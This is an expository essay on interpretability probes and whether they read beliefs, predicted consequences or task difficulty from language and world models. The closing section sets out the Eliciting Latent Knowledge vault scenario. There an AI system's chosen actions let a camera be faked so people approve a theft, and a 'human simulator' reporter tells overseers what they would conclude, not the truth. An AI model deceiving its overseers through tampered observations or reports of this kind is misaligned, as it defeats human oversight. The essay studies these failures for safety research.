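Accuracy means that the decoded beliefs are mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. People attribute beliefs to language models partly to explain why the models succeed at so many tasks, and true beliefs explain success better than false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting an unknown language, which requires assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. But researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, where many other properties coincide with truth. A probe could score just as well by detecting whether a claim is easy to verify online.

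Coherence means that the decoded beliefs fit together. A model that strongly believes a claim should strongly disbelieve its negation, and rephrasing the claim should make no difference. The probe should also work on combinations, so if it can read "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author", it should be able to read the two joined by "and". Without coherence, nobody could say what the model believes. Researchers can check coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Coherence is a weak test because the check doesn't use the answers. A probe that tracks the opinions of most Westerners could pass, since those opinions are roughly coherent. A damage probe that actually detects whether the vase stands on the right will also give "damage" and "no damage" probabilities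 that add up to 1.

Uniformity means that the same decoding method works in every subject area. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement, because it lets researchers train a probe where they know the answers and use it where they don't. A model could still track the truth without meeting this requirement if it did so differently in each subject. They cite a 2023 study by Marks and Tegmark as weak evidence that models do fail it, because truth sometimes lay along different directions for positive and negative statements about cities. Uniformity alone proves little, since a probe for sentence length also works in every subject area.

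Use means that the model's output depends on the representation in the way it would depend on a belief. In one of their examples, a model must choose an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, it should switch to the newspaper. Interventions like this are the main test of use, but they are harder to interpret for beliefs than for grammar, because the effect of a belief depends on the model's aims. For example, true beliefs are as useful for lying as for speaking honestly. A model can also use information that is not a belief about what is true, as BERT does with verbs.

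### Negated sentences

Herrmann and Levinstein's main evidence against relying on accuracy comes from adding negated sentences to the test data. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, and the probes scored well. But the datasets contained sentences like "Penguins can fly" and none like "Penguins cannot fly". With negated sentences added, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method, which is about as good as guessing. Training the probes on some other negated sentences didn't help. The probes had probably learned something other than truth that correlated with it in sentences without a "not".

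Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute the failure to the language models instead. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics, such as cities and chemical symbols, and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. They worked on four topics with Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with the version of the 70B model trained to follow instructions. The probes scored 1.0 on the trained Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.50 to 0.58 on a copy with random weights, where 0.5 is chance, so they could not have produced the distinction between true and false statements by themselves.

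The result is an improvement, though Bao and colleagues count any score above 0.5 as success, which is a low threshold. The original lesson still holds, because if a small model has no consistent representation of truth, a probe that scores over 80% on it isn't measuring its beliefs. For a damage probe, the nearest thing to a negation is a plan with the usual signs of damage and something that cancels them, such as an arm that heads straight for the vase but stops before reaching it.

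### Representations that can be wrong

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) gives a shorter list of conditions, which apply to representations of any property, not only truth. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property for some input. Harding offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

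The third criterion is meant to explain failures. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A natural explanation is that BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb, which makes sense only if that representation can be wrong. Harding counts a representation as wrong if it leads the rest of the model to process the input as though the input had a property it lacks.

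The criterion also separates representing from one philosophical notion of information. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains, the philosopher Fred Dretske held that nothing can carry the information that a vase will break unless the vase will break. If representing meant carrying information in that sense, no representation could be false. Mutual information is looser because it is a property of many cases together, so a state can be highly informative overall but misleading in one case. High mutual information therefore doesn't identify the misleading cases or show what the model did in them. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue, criticizes most interpretability work for not dealing with misrepresentation, a standard difficulty.

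Herrmann and Levinstein consider the third criterion redundant for beliefs, because anything that marks claims as true or false can mark one wrongly. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects it for representations in general. A driver who stays on the highways will do as well with a map of Toronto that gets only the highways right as with a perfect map, while someone who always holds a good map upside down will reliably get lost. Errors in a representation therefore don't explain failure by themselves, because success also depends on how the system uses the representation. Yetman adds that knowledge is a kind of representation that can't be false.

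These examples count against a simple link between misrepresentation and failure, but Harding already allows that a wrong representation need not harm performance. The Toronto map misrepresents the side streets, so it isn't an example of a representation that couldn't be wrong. The point about knowledge is stronger, but it has little force for beliefs, because a person who knows that the vase is glass has a true belief, and the same kind of mental state could have been false.

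### A probe that is more accurate than the model

For a consequence probe, the possibility of error has a consequence that is easy to calculate. Suppose a world model's own forecast of whether a vase will break is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. A probe that faithfully reports the forecast makes the same 100 errors, so it scores 90% against what really happens. A probe that scores 97% makes only 30 errors. If y of them fall in cases where the forecast is right, the numbers are:

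| | Forecast right | Forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 900 − y | 70 + y |
| Probe wrong | y | 30 − y |

The probe and the forecast disagree when exactly one of them is right, which happens in 70 + 2y cases. Since y lies between 0 and 30, they disagree in 7% to 13% of cases. The probe that scores 97% is therefore at most 93% accurate as a report of the forecast. The probe that scores 90% may match the forecast perfectly, but it could also disagree with it in up to 20% of cases, because two predictors that each score 90% can make entirely different mistakes.

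The probe may have scored better because it added knowledge of its own. For example, the latent state might record that a vase is shiny, and the probe, trained on real outcomes, might have learned that shiny vases break, even though the model forecasts that every knock will be harmless. Another possible explanation is that the model represents more than its forecast shows. The small language model in Villuri and colleagues' experiment called every conclusion valid, but it represented more than those answers showed.

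To tell these apart, an engineer has to examine the cases where the model errs, because everywhere else a faithful report and a correct prediction are the same. The useful cases are the 70 or more in which the forecast is wrong and the probe is right, and the engineer has to check what else the model does in them. If the planner rates a harmful route as highly as harmless routes that are otherwise alike, it shows no sign of having the probe's information, and the probe probably supplied that information itself. If the planner rates the harmful route lower, even slightly, some part of the system has information that the forecast doesn't express.

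This test needs a way to determine what the model predicts without training another probe on outcomes, since that probe would raise the same question. One option is to have the model encode the same scene with the vase intact and with the vase broken, then check which encoding is closer to the predicted latent state.

Engineers can also create errors on purpose. As Herrmann and Levinstein note, people who control a model's training data could trick it into having terrible beliefs. A world model trained in a simulator where glass bounces should forecast that a glass vase will survive a fall. The engineers could then train a damage probe on other materials that the model forecasts correctly, and test it on glass. If the probe tracks the model's expectations, it should wrongly predict that the vase will be undamaged.

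The wax experiment by Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy shows why someone might want a probe to repeat a model's mistakes. A probe that correctly classified lifting the pan as safe would have scored better than their colour-only model's mistaken forecast. But anyone who treated the probe's output as the robot's belief would have expected the robot to lift the pan, which it usually failed to do.

### Belief inferred from behaviour alone

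Some philosophers think looking for a belief inside the model is unnecessary. Interpretationists hold that a system has a belief if attributing that belief, along with suitable desires, predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, based an experiment on this view. They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment turned out. For each case they asked 16 questions, including a request for a probability and 13 yes-or-no decisions.

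They then assumed that a single number z between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers. The probability of a "yes" on decision j has to rise with z:

logit Pr(a_j = 1 | z) = α_j + β_j · logit(z),  with β_j > 0

Here logit(x) is log(x / (1 − x)), and α_j and β_j are constants for each decision. If a model had no settled view of a case, no single number could predict its answers. For the most capable models, a value of z inferred from some of the answers ranked the others with a score of 0.8 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. Adding a second number did not noticeably improve the predictions.

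A harder test used decisions that differ only in presentation. A model might be told to act if the probability exceeds one third, told that missing an event is penalised twice as heavily as a false alarm, or offered a bet that wins two points or loses one. All three call for the same decision from someone maximising expected points. Weaker models often needed a higher z to act when the question was about a bet, but this effect largely disappeared in the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra. For the best models, asking for one probability also recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of the full set of answers.

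This is strong evidence that "belief" is a useful word for predicting what these models do, at least in one-off decisions. Engineers can also use z to test probes. Because z comes from the model's answers and not from the outcome, it can be wrong, and where it differs from the truth, an engineer can check which of the two a probe follows. The probe reading and z have to come from the same run of the model, because when Smolin and Wilder let two models reason before answering, about half of the variation in the probabilities given for a case depended on which line of reasoning the model had started with.

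The weakness of the approach is that a model that pretended consistently would also produce a good z. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

### What a model says in a role

Role-playing separates what a model says from what it might believe. For example, a language model playing Aristotle will say that the Sun orbits the Earth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) reports a test of whether truth probes track what the character would believe or what the model itself might believe. The test used 15 characters: ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five typical people of an era. Each character had 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and 120 false statements on the same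 topics that the character would have rejected. Both sets are false by today's knowledge, so a difference in probe scores between them should come from the role.

They trained probes on 800 true and 800 false statements and set the scale so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. They also presented false statements as the model's own, challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and asked further questions whose answers depended on the false claim.

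A written instruction was enough to make Llama 3.3 70B give the character's identity every time. The researchers compared this with three kinds of training. One used 300 question-and-answer pairs in character. Another, Open Character Training, is a longer procedure that also trains the model on its own self-descriptions in the role. The third produced emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave much more widely. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

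| Training | Rise in probe score for false claims | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row concerns different statements, and its probe figure comes from those that deny or excuse historical atrocities, where the shift was largest.

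After training on in-character answers, the model spoke convincingly as Darwin but usually dropped his false beliefs when challenged, often while staying in the role. It defended claims that were both true and accepted in the character's time 64.9% of the time. The probe scores fit this pattern, with the character's false beliefs at 0.43 on the scale and those true claims at 0.86. The relationship was weaker across individual statements. The model defended about 7% of statements with probe scores one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above.

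The probes therefore did separate the role from something more stable, and the model's behaviour under challenge supports this. The result for Open Character Training is less clear. It made the model defend false claims about as often as emergent misalignment did, but raised the probe score less than half as much, and nobody has an independent measure of belief that could show whether the behaviour or the probe score is more reliable. Sturgeon and colleagues also warn that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement sounds. They fitted new probes for the trained models, using today's facts as labels. Such a probe could partly compensate for a change in the model's beliefs, although for emergent misalignment the original probe gave equal or larger shifts.

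### Answer probabilities and calibrated probes

In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026), Yu, Li and colleagues argue that probes for correctness, safety or bias mostly track the total probability the model gives to each answer, across all the ways of giving it. They trained correctness probes on two sets of correctly labelled pairs of right and wrong answers. The model strongly favoured the right answers in the first set and the wrong answers in the second. On new questions, probes trained on the first set did better than choosing the answer whose words the model found most likely, while probes trained on the second set did worse than this baseline in all twelve combinations of model and dataset.

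They also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to give a higher score to the one the model preferred. With Qwen2.5-7B, these probes still picked the right answer to 78% of questions in ARC-Challenge, a science test, compared with 50% for choosing the answer with the most likely wording. Similarly, a fixed vector they built to push Gemma-3-4B towards right answers favoured the wrong answer when the model already leaned towards it.

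The experiments show that a probe trained on correct labels can end up measuring the model's preferences, but the model may still have a separate representation of correctness. In the second training set, "right" and "less probable" always went together, so the probes could have learned either property, and they learned the one that was easier to read.

For the question of belief, the finding is less deflating than it sounds. A probe that follows the model's preferred answer is wrong when the model is wrong, as a report of belief should be. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, even define a model's strength of belief by such probabilities. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and compare the ways of agreeing with the ways of disagreeing:

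cr(p) = P(agree) / (P(agree) + P(disagree))

They concede that this fails for a model that can lie, and it would presumably fail for one playing Aristotle too.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, instead take the probabilities from calibrated probes as estimates of belief. Their probes sort statements into true, false and neither, and they count a statement as believed if "true" is the most probable of the three. To measure how stable a belief P is, they take each other statement x that the model doesn't reject and get the probe's score for "Given x, P". The belief's stability is the share of these scores that stay above a threshold. If a model finds both "Oslo is in Norway" and "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, its belief about Oslo is fragile, even if the probe scores that belief highly on its own.

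The best argument for this approach is that its estimates are roughly consistent with one another and predict something new. On average they needed only small adjustments to obey the rules of probability, although at most 0.21% of the pairs of statements obeyed them exactly. When a simulated user kept disagreeing, the model's confidence moved more for less stable beliefs than for more stable ones with similar probe probabilities in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The evidence from each combination is weak, since the 95% interval lay wholly above zero in only 11 of them.

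However, calibration measures how well the probe's scores match the facts, not how well they match the model's confidence. When a calibrated probe gives 80% to a group of statements, about 80% of them are true. If the model is overconfident, a well-calibrated probe's scores will not show it. The main behavioural test also used only statements on which the model's first answer agreed with the probe, so it left out the cases that could show whether the probe's score reflects the facts or the model's confidence. Dies and colleagues describe the probabilities as estimates of support, not as direct observations of what the model believes.

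### Sceptics about belief

Some researchers deny that language models have any beliefs for a probe to find. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan wrote in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it achieves that goal. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans track the truth at least some of the time because doing so helps them leave descendants.

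The network trained on Othello still made legal moves 99.98% of the time after training on data that left out a quarter of the possible games. A table of memorised games could hardly do that, and Yetman cites the result against the related doubt that language models only look up memorised patterns. The result is evidence that the network represents the board, but Yetman takes no position on whether such representations are beliefs.

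Hofweber and colleagues give the sceptics a better argument, because it grants that the model represents the world. Tracks in the snow carry information about which animals passed, but they are not beliefs, and even a genuine representation may not be one. Someone who falsely believes they are a head chef has made a mistake, because a belief is supposed to be true, but someone who only imagines being one has not. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text are supposed to help predict text. If a false but simple picture of the world did that best, it would not be a mistake by the standards of the model's training. Hofweber and colleagues think this rules out beliefs in such models, but perhaps not in models that people have trained further to be truthful or connected to the world through a camera.

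By this reasoning, a robot's world model is a better candidate for having beliefs than a model trained only on text. Its training compares each forecast with what the camera shows next, so a false forecast counts as an error. But if a crack in a vase barely changes the encoded image, a forecast that misses the crack produces almost no training error, and it is doubtful whether the model is wrong in the sense that a belief requires.

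## Whether the model or the probe worked out the consequence

The two sides of this dispute agree on the mathematics. Hewitt and Liang themselves point out that if a representation preserves its whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that it is empty to ask whether the model or the probe worked out the answer, while people who use control tasks conclude that the question matters. If a good enough probe would score 98% on a plain recording of a planner's input, a score of 98% on the planner's latent state means little until someone knows what the planner contributed. Zhu and Rudzicz agree that the question matters, because the model learning a task is different from the probe learning it.

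Pimentel and colleagues end by urging researchers to study how easily a probe can extract information, instead of the probe's size or the amount of information. An experiment can do this by comparing how well the same kind of probe predicts an outcome from the model's activations and from its inputs, then checking whether the model's training accounts for the difference.

### Five outcomes in a household game

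Guo and colleagues' linear consequence probes on Qwen2.5-3B are a good test case because the paper reports several controls on the same data. The probes predicted whether the target object would be held, hot, clean, cool or in the receptacle named in the action. The researchers took up to eight moments from each game and tried up to six actions at each, including some that fail. The test set had 1,110 take, put and move actions from 134 new games, and 2,102 heating, cleaning and cooling actions from 75 of those games.

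These are the balanced accuracies, in percent, for commands that had different outcomes at different moments of the same game:

| Input or rule | Held | In receptacle | Hot | Clean | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words of the action | 52.6 | 49.5 | 52.5 | 46.6 | 47.3 |
| Assume the action changes nothing | 77.0 | 66.4 | 85.6 | 85.1 | 82.6 |
| Words of the goal, history and action | 77.1 | 71.3 | – | – | – |
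| Activations, random weights | 65.0 | 68.0 | – | – | – |
| Activations, random labels (control task) | 56.9 | 60.2 | – | – | – |
| Activations, trained Qwen2.5-3B | 97.7 | 98.4 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 98.6 |

The words of the action can be used to test whether the probe detects something that merely accompanies the outcome. A probe could learn which commands usually succeed, but on these cases, relying on that knowledge lowers the score to about 50%.

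The second row, which also concerns accompaniment, uses the simulator's true state before the action and predicts that nothing will change. A hot mug usually stays hot, so this rule reaches 85.6% accuracy for heat. A probe could therefore score fairly high on a model that tracked only the present and anticipated no consequences. Only the last 14 points show that the activations contain information about the change.

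The control using the words of the history is some evidence against the probe relying on simple cues in the text, including how long the game has lasted, since a longer history contains more words. The random network control is some evidence against the probe working out the answer from any scrambled copy of the input. To test for memorization, Guo and colleagues gave each type of action, such as taking a mug from a shelf, one fixed random label. The low scores show that the probe couldn't memorize such a list well. But this control adds little on these cases, because a memorized list of action types would not help when the same command has different outcomes.

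The last three controls don't cover heat, cleanliness or coolness, so the evidence for those outcomes is weaker even though their scores are higher. None of the controls can distinguish an outcome the model uses from one it only encodes.

The test set's design also rules out a shortcut in which the probe identifies the game and predicts that a command will work because it usually works there. Each game has at most eight moments, and both outcomes occur among them, so such a probe would be wrong at least once for every seven times it was right. Its balanced accuracy for "held" or "in receptacle" could not exceed 87.5%, well below the 98% that the real probes reached.

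### Combining the action with the situation

The probes are linear, which limits how much of the consequence they could have worked out themselves, as a simplified version of the rule for "held" shows. Suppose an action succeeds only if the agent is at the place the command names, and suppose an object the agent isn't holding is at that place.

| Held before | Agent at the named place | Held after "take" | Held after "put" |
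|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | no |

A linear probe whose inputs are the verb, the place and whether the agent holds the object must give "at the named place" a single weight. That weight has to be positive to get the first two rows right, where being there changes the result of "take" from no to yes, and negative to get the last two rows right, where being there changes the result of "put" from yes to no. The best possible score for such a probe is therefore seven out of eight.

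The real probes got almost everything right. If the real game resembles this one, something before the probe must have combined the action with the situation, as when a planner multiplies the arm's side by the vase's side. Probes on random layers reached only 65% and 68%, even though those layers also combine their inputs, so the combining probably depends on what Qwen2.5-3B learned in training.

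However, the random network is a weak baseline. Predicting whether the agent will hold a mug requires finding the parts of the history that mention the mug and the agent's last move, and a network with random weights has no particular tendency to pick those out. Its low score may therefore reflect a failure to represent the current state, which is little evidence about whether the trained model computes the next one.

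### Readable consequences and poor decisions

The probe scores were already nearly perfect before the model had trained on any household game, and they stayed nearly perfect while Guo and colleagues' method raised the model's success on unseen games from 60.4% to 91.8%. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model had the knowledge from the start and that their training taught it to use that knowledge.

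The method holds the moment in the game fixed, changes the goal, and trains the policy to rank the same actions differently. The paper compares it with a simpler version that used the same ranking method and as many updates but only the original goals. The simpler version still raised success to 85.9%, but it hardly improved decisions that depend on the goal. On pairs of goals that call for different actions at the same moment, it got both right about 24% of the time, up from 19.5%. Execution improved more, with invalid actions falling from 11.9 to 4.2 per game. About 25 of the 31 points gained in success can therefore come without much better use of the goal.

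The pairs themselves are better evidence. Training with alternative goals raised the share of pairs with two correct choices to about 47%. It also reduced how often the policy picked the action that suited the other goal, from about 23% of decisions to 6.4%. The policy seems to have begun to connect what an action does with what the goal requires. But it could also have learned to read goals more carefully, and it still failed on more than half the pairs.

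Guo and colleagues did not change the decoded outcome inside the model, so they infer from behaviour alone that the model uses it. That inference is harder because the probe reads the activations at the last token (a word or part of a word) of the action. The policy writes its actions one token at a time, so by then it has already chosen the action, and activations at that position can affect only what comes next, such as whether the policy stops writing. The same information may exist at earlier tokens, when it could still guide the choice, but Guo and colleagues did not probe those positions.

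In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave language models the first line of a couplet and trained linear probes at the line break to predict the word that would end the second line. The largest models of three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, all encoded the coming rhyme there. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a line that called for a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the completions switched to the new rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost none did, although replacing the activations at the first line's rhyme word worked well. Those two models apparently used the information at that word and not the copy that the probe had found at the line break.

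A bad decision also doesn't show that a model ignores what it knows. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) gave 18 systems nearly 20,000 situations from household games, customer service and other tasks. For each situation, they asked for the next action and, separately, for facts such as what the agent was carrying. Among the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of the wrong actions came in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly. In ALFWorld, telling one of these systems its next sub-goal raised its accuracy by 16 points, while no set of facts raised it by more than 5. The study covered only facts about the present and past, and it measured only answers, so it can't show what happened inside the models. Still, the policy that Guo and colleagues trained only on demonstrations may have failed for a similar reason, perhaps knowing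 what each action would do but not which result it needed next.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

The household probes predict an immediate outcome, but many researchers want to predict whether an agent's whole attempt at a task will fail. A probe can do well at this just by recognizing hard tasks.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks. An agent solved one in nine of ten attempts and the other in one of ten. Consider a predictor that scores every attempt using only its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. The ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs of one failure and one success. The predictor ranks 81 pairs correctly and one incorrectly. The other 18 pairs come from the same task and are ties, which count half. Its AUROC is therefore (81 + 9) / 100 =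 0.90, though it cannot distinguish failures from successes within a task.

The general formula separates the two kinds of pairs:

A_pooled = w · A_within + (1 − w) · A_cross

Here w is the share of pairs in which the same model attempted the same task. In the example, w is 0.18, A_within is 0.5 and A_cross is 81/82. But w is tiny in large datasets. In one of the study's collections, about 0.07% of the pairs came from the same task, so the usual score gave almost no information about individual attempts.

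The study tested hidden-state probes on two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, each of which had attempted the same 500 programming tasks ten times. Linear probes read the activations after one, three, five and ten turns. Within a task, their average AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance. Only one setting, with Qwen at 0.551, was significantly above chance. The same activations revealed the length of the run and the code repository almost perfectly, so the weak result wasn't simply a failure of the probes. Three simple length features beat the best Laguna probe on the pooled score by 0.03 to 0.09, but scored about 0.50 within a task.

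These results don't rule out a weak signal. The experiment with Laguna could reliably detect a within-task AUROC only if it was about 0.554 or higher, so it could have missed a true value of 0.53. Signals also grow as an attempt proceeds. In another collection, the AUROC of a predictor that used the agent's visible behaviour rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

The same issue arises in mathematics. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, reconstructed a published probe that predicts from the first four tokens of a solution whether the final answer will be right. Its pooled AUROC was 0.849, but its AUROC among attempts at the same problem was 0.496, about chance. When a dataset has only one attempt per problem, there are no attempts at the same problem to compare, so the pooled score can't by itself show that a probe detects anything about the attempt rather than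 the problem.

Guo and colleagues' same-command cases largely avoid this problem because they vary the outcome within a game. But comparing immediate with distant outcomes puts the failure probes at somewhat of a disadvantage. The situation and the action determine an object's location, while an agent's success after five turns may depend on choices it has not made yet. Bulut's data show how undetermined a result can be. He continued partial solutions several times and examined 148 that had succeeded in one to three of four tries. After eight tries, 55 of them had still succeeded between three and five times. If a partial solution succeeds half the time, no reading of the activations at that point could predict which continuation will be right.

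### A floor and a ceiling

Garg proposes judging every probe score by how much of the gap between a floor and a ceiling it recovers. For a numerical quantity T, both are shares of T's variance that a perfect predictor could explain, from a chosen set of simple inputs O for the floor and from the full input I for the ceiling:

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

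Garg applied this to scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, with a target that depends partly on how much a gene's activity varies between cells. The probe scored 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. In the first dataset, knowing how thoroughly the laboratory had read each cell's genetic material was enough to score 0.60. With that floor and a ceiling of about 0.97, the probe recovered (0.81 − 0.60) / (0.97 − 0.60), or 57% of the gap. In the second dataset the floor was only 0.13, and the probe recovered 52%. The model therefore added a similar share of the available information in both datasets, even though the raw scores were very different.

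The gap can shrink for two reasons. The outcome may hardly depend on the hidden fact, in which case the floor rises towards the ceiling. If almost every vase on the table is made of rubber, for example, a model gains little by knowing where the vase stands. Or the input may reveal almost nothing about the hidden fact, in which case the ceiling falls towards the floor. Garg proves a limit for this second case. Let Z be the hidden fact, X the extra evidence about it, and M the most that T can change when Z changes. With information measured in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits),

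gap ≤ M² · I(X; Z | O) / (2 · Var(T))

Suppose damage is 0 or 1 and equally likely, so that M is 1 and Var(T) is 0.25. If a dark camera image provides only 0.01 nats of information about the vase's position, the gap is at most 0.02. If a probe barely beat the floor, we would then learn more about the camera than about the model.

For the failure probes, the floor is the score that task difficulty alone would give, but nobody has measured the ceiling, which is the best score any probe could reach at that point in the run. A within-task score of 0.51 could mean that the activations lack information about a failure already under way, or that the failure had not yet begun. Researchers could estimate the ceiling by restarting the agent many times from the same point, as Bulut did with solutions.

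For the household probes, the ceiling must be close to 100%, but the floor is uncertain. The probe for "held" recovers 95% of the gap if the floor is the words of the action, and 90% if it is the words of the history. If a better reader of the text scored 95%, the probe would recover only 54% of the remaining gap. Underestimating the floor therefore makes a model look better than it is, and Garg recommends reporting a series of increasingly demanding floors.

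Other studies suggest that a strong text baseline can nearly close the gap. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* set a rule in advance that a probe would count as using information in the hidden states only if it beat the best baseline without them by 0.05 AUROC. Its probe for correct answers scored 0.81 on both models. A classifier using eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checked its work, scored 0.78 on one model and 0.77 on the other, so the probe missed the required margin on both.

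A probe still needs such a baseline when it compares attempts at the same task. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a test of a hidden-state probe on 73 pairs, each with a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so the probe can't gain from detecting how hard the question is. The probe ranked the right answer higher in 74% of pairs, and a classifier that used only the words in the same 48 tokens did so in 75%.

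### Evidence that would move each side

A higher accuracy score would not change the information theorists' minds, because they already expect a good probe to do well. They would have more reason to care whether the model or the probe worked out the consequence if ease of extraction predicted something about the model that the amount of information doesn't. Researchers could measure how many labelled games a linear probe needs for many outcomes and positions, and then test whether changing the activations has more effect where the probe needs fewer games. Ma and Rui's results are discouraging, because most of their models encoded the rhyme at the line break but did not use it there. But they studied only one task, and a weak relationship might still appear across many tasks.

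The argument from controls would be weaker if a better text baseline matched the probe. Guo and colleagues' baseline counts words, so it can't reliably identify where the agent went last. A small network that processes the history in order, trained on the same 120 games, would be a fairer comparison. If it matched the probe's 98%, the probe's score would no longer be evidence that the language model had contributed anything. The case that the model worked out the consequence would be much stronger than it is now if the network stayed near the word-counting baseline's 77%.

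A second test would train the probe for "held" only on "take" commands and try it on "put" commands. In the simplified game, a probe that combined the facts itself would learn that the agent ends up with the object if it already held the object or stands at the named place. That rule is right in only two of the four "put" cases. If the model had already worked out whether the agent would hold the object, and stored the answer in the same way for both verbs, the probe would get all four right. Success would be strong evidence that the model worked out the consequence, but failure would be less conclusive, since the model might store the answer differently for each verb.

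Neither test would show that the policy uses the answer. To show that, researchers would have to find the predicted outcome before the policy starts writing its action, change that prediction, and see whether the policy chooses a different action.

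## Whether accuracy on cases people can check carries over to the rest

Guo and colleagues could check every prediction of their household probes because a simulator recorded whether the agent held the mug. People most want a consequence probe for plans whose results they can't check, so they have to measure its accuracy on other, easier cases.

### A diamond behind a tampered camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault where an AI system protects a diamond from thieves. The system's predictor takes camera images and a possible sequence of actions and outputs what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a fake image of it, and people watching the predicted video would approve.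 Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must contain information about the tampering, because it predicted the fake image.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes training a reporter on the predictor's latent state to answer questions such as whether the diamond in a vault is still on its pedestal. People supply the labels, and they can be confident only in simple situations, such as when a weak AI runs the vault and they can follow everything it does.

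Two very different reporters would do well in those situations. One is a direct translator, which outputs what the predictor represents as true, and the other is a human simulator, which outputs what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | safe | safe |
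| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | stolen | stolen |
| A thief takes it behind a fake image | Diamond | stolen | safe |
| It stays, but the camera shows an old image | Empty pedestal | safe | stolen |

### What another thousand checked cases would add

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a test result should change anyone's mind about which reporter they have:

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(result | translator) / P(result | simulator)

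The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose each reporter gives the answer in the table with probability 0.98 and the other answer with probability 0.02. When the diamond stays and the camera shows it, the ratio is 0.98/0.98 if the reporter answers "safe" and 0.02/0.02 if it answers "stolen", so it equals 1 either way. Even a thousand such cases therefore leave the odds between translator and simulator unchanged, whatever the score. A score of 98% is still evidence against reporters that can't handle simple cases.

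A correctly labelled theft behind a fake image is evidence for the translator over the simulator. The translator answers "stolen" with probability 0.98 and the simulator with probability 0.02, so a correct answer multiplies the odds in favor of the translator by 49. Someone who initially thought the simulator a hundred times more likely should, after two correct answers, think the translator about 24 times more likely (49 × 49 / 100), provided the two cases are independent. Ten versions of the same trick provide little more evidence than one, because a reporter might have learned to recognize only that trick.

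Mistaken labels have the opposite effect. Suppose a trick fools people into mislabelling 10 of 1,000 cases. A perfect human simulator repeats all ten mistakes and scores 100%, while a perfect direct translator scores 99%. Christiano and colleagues point out that training on such labels favours the simulator. Choosing the reporter with the higher score also favours it.

### Other reasons to expect a translator

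If accuracy on simple cases can't change the odds of a translator, something else has to make one likely in the first place. The Alignment Research Center, which had published the vault problem, ran a contest for ideas that drew 197 proposals, described in its *ELK prize results* (2022). The Center looked for any conceivable situation in which a proposal would fail, so its counterexamples show that a proposal can fail but not how often it would.

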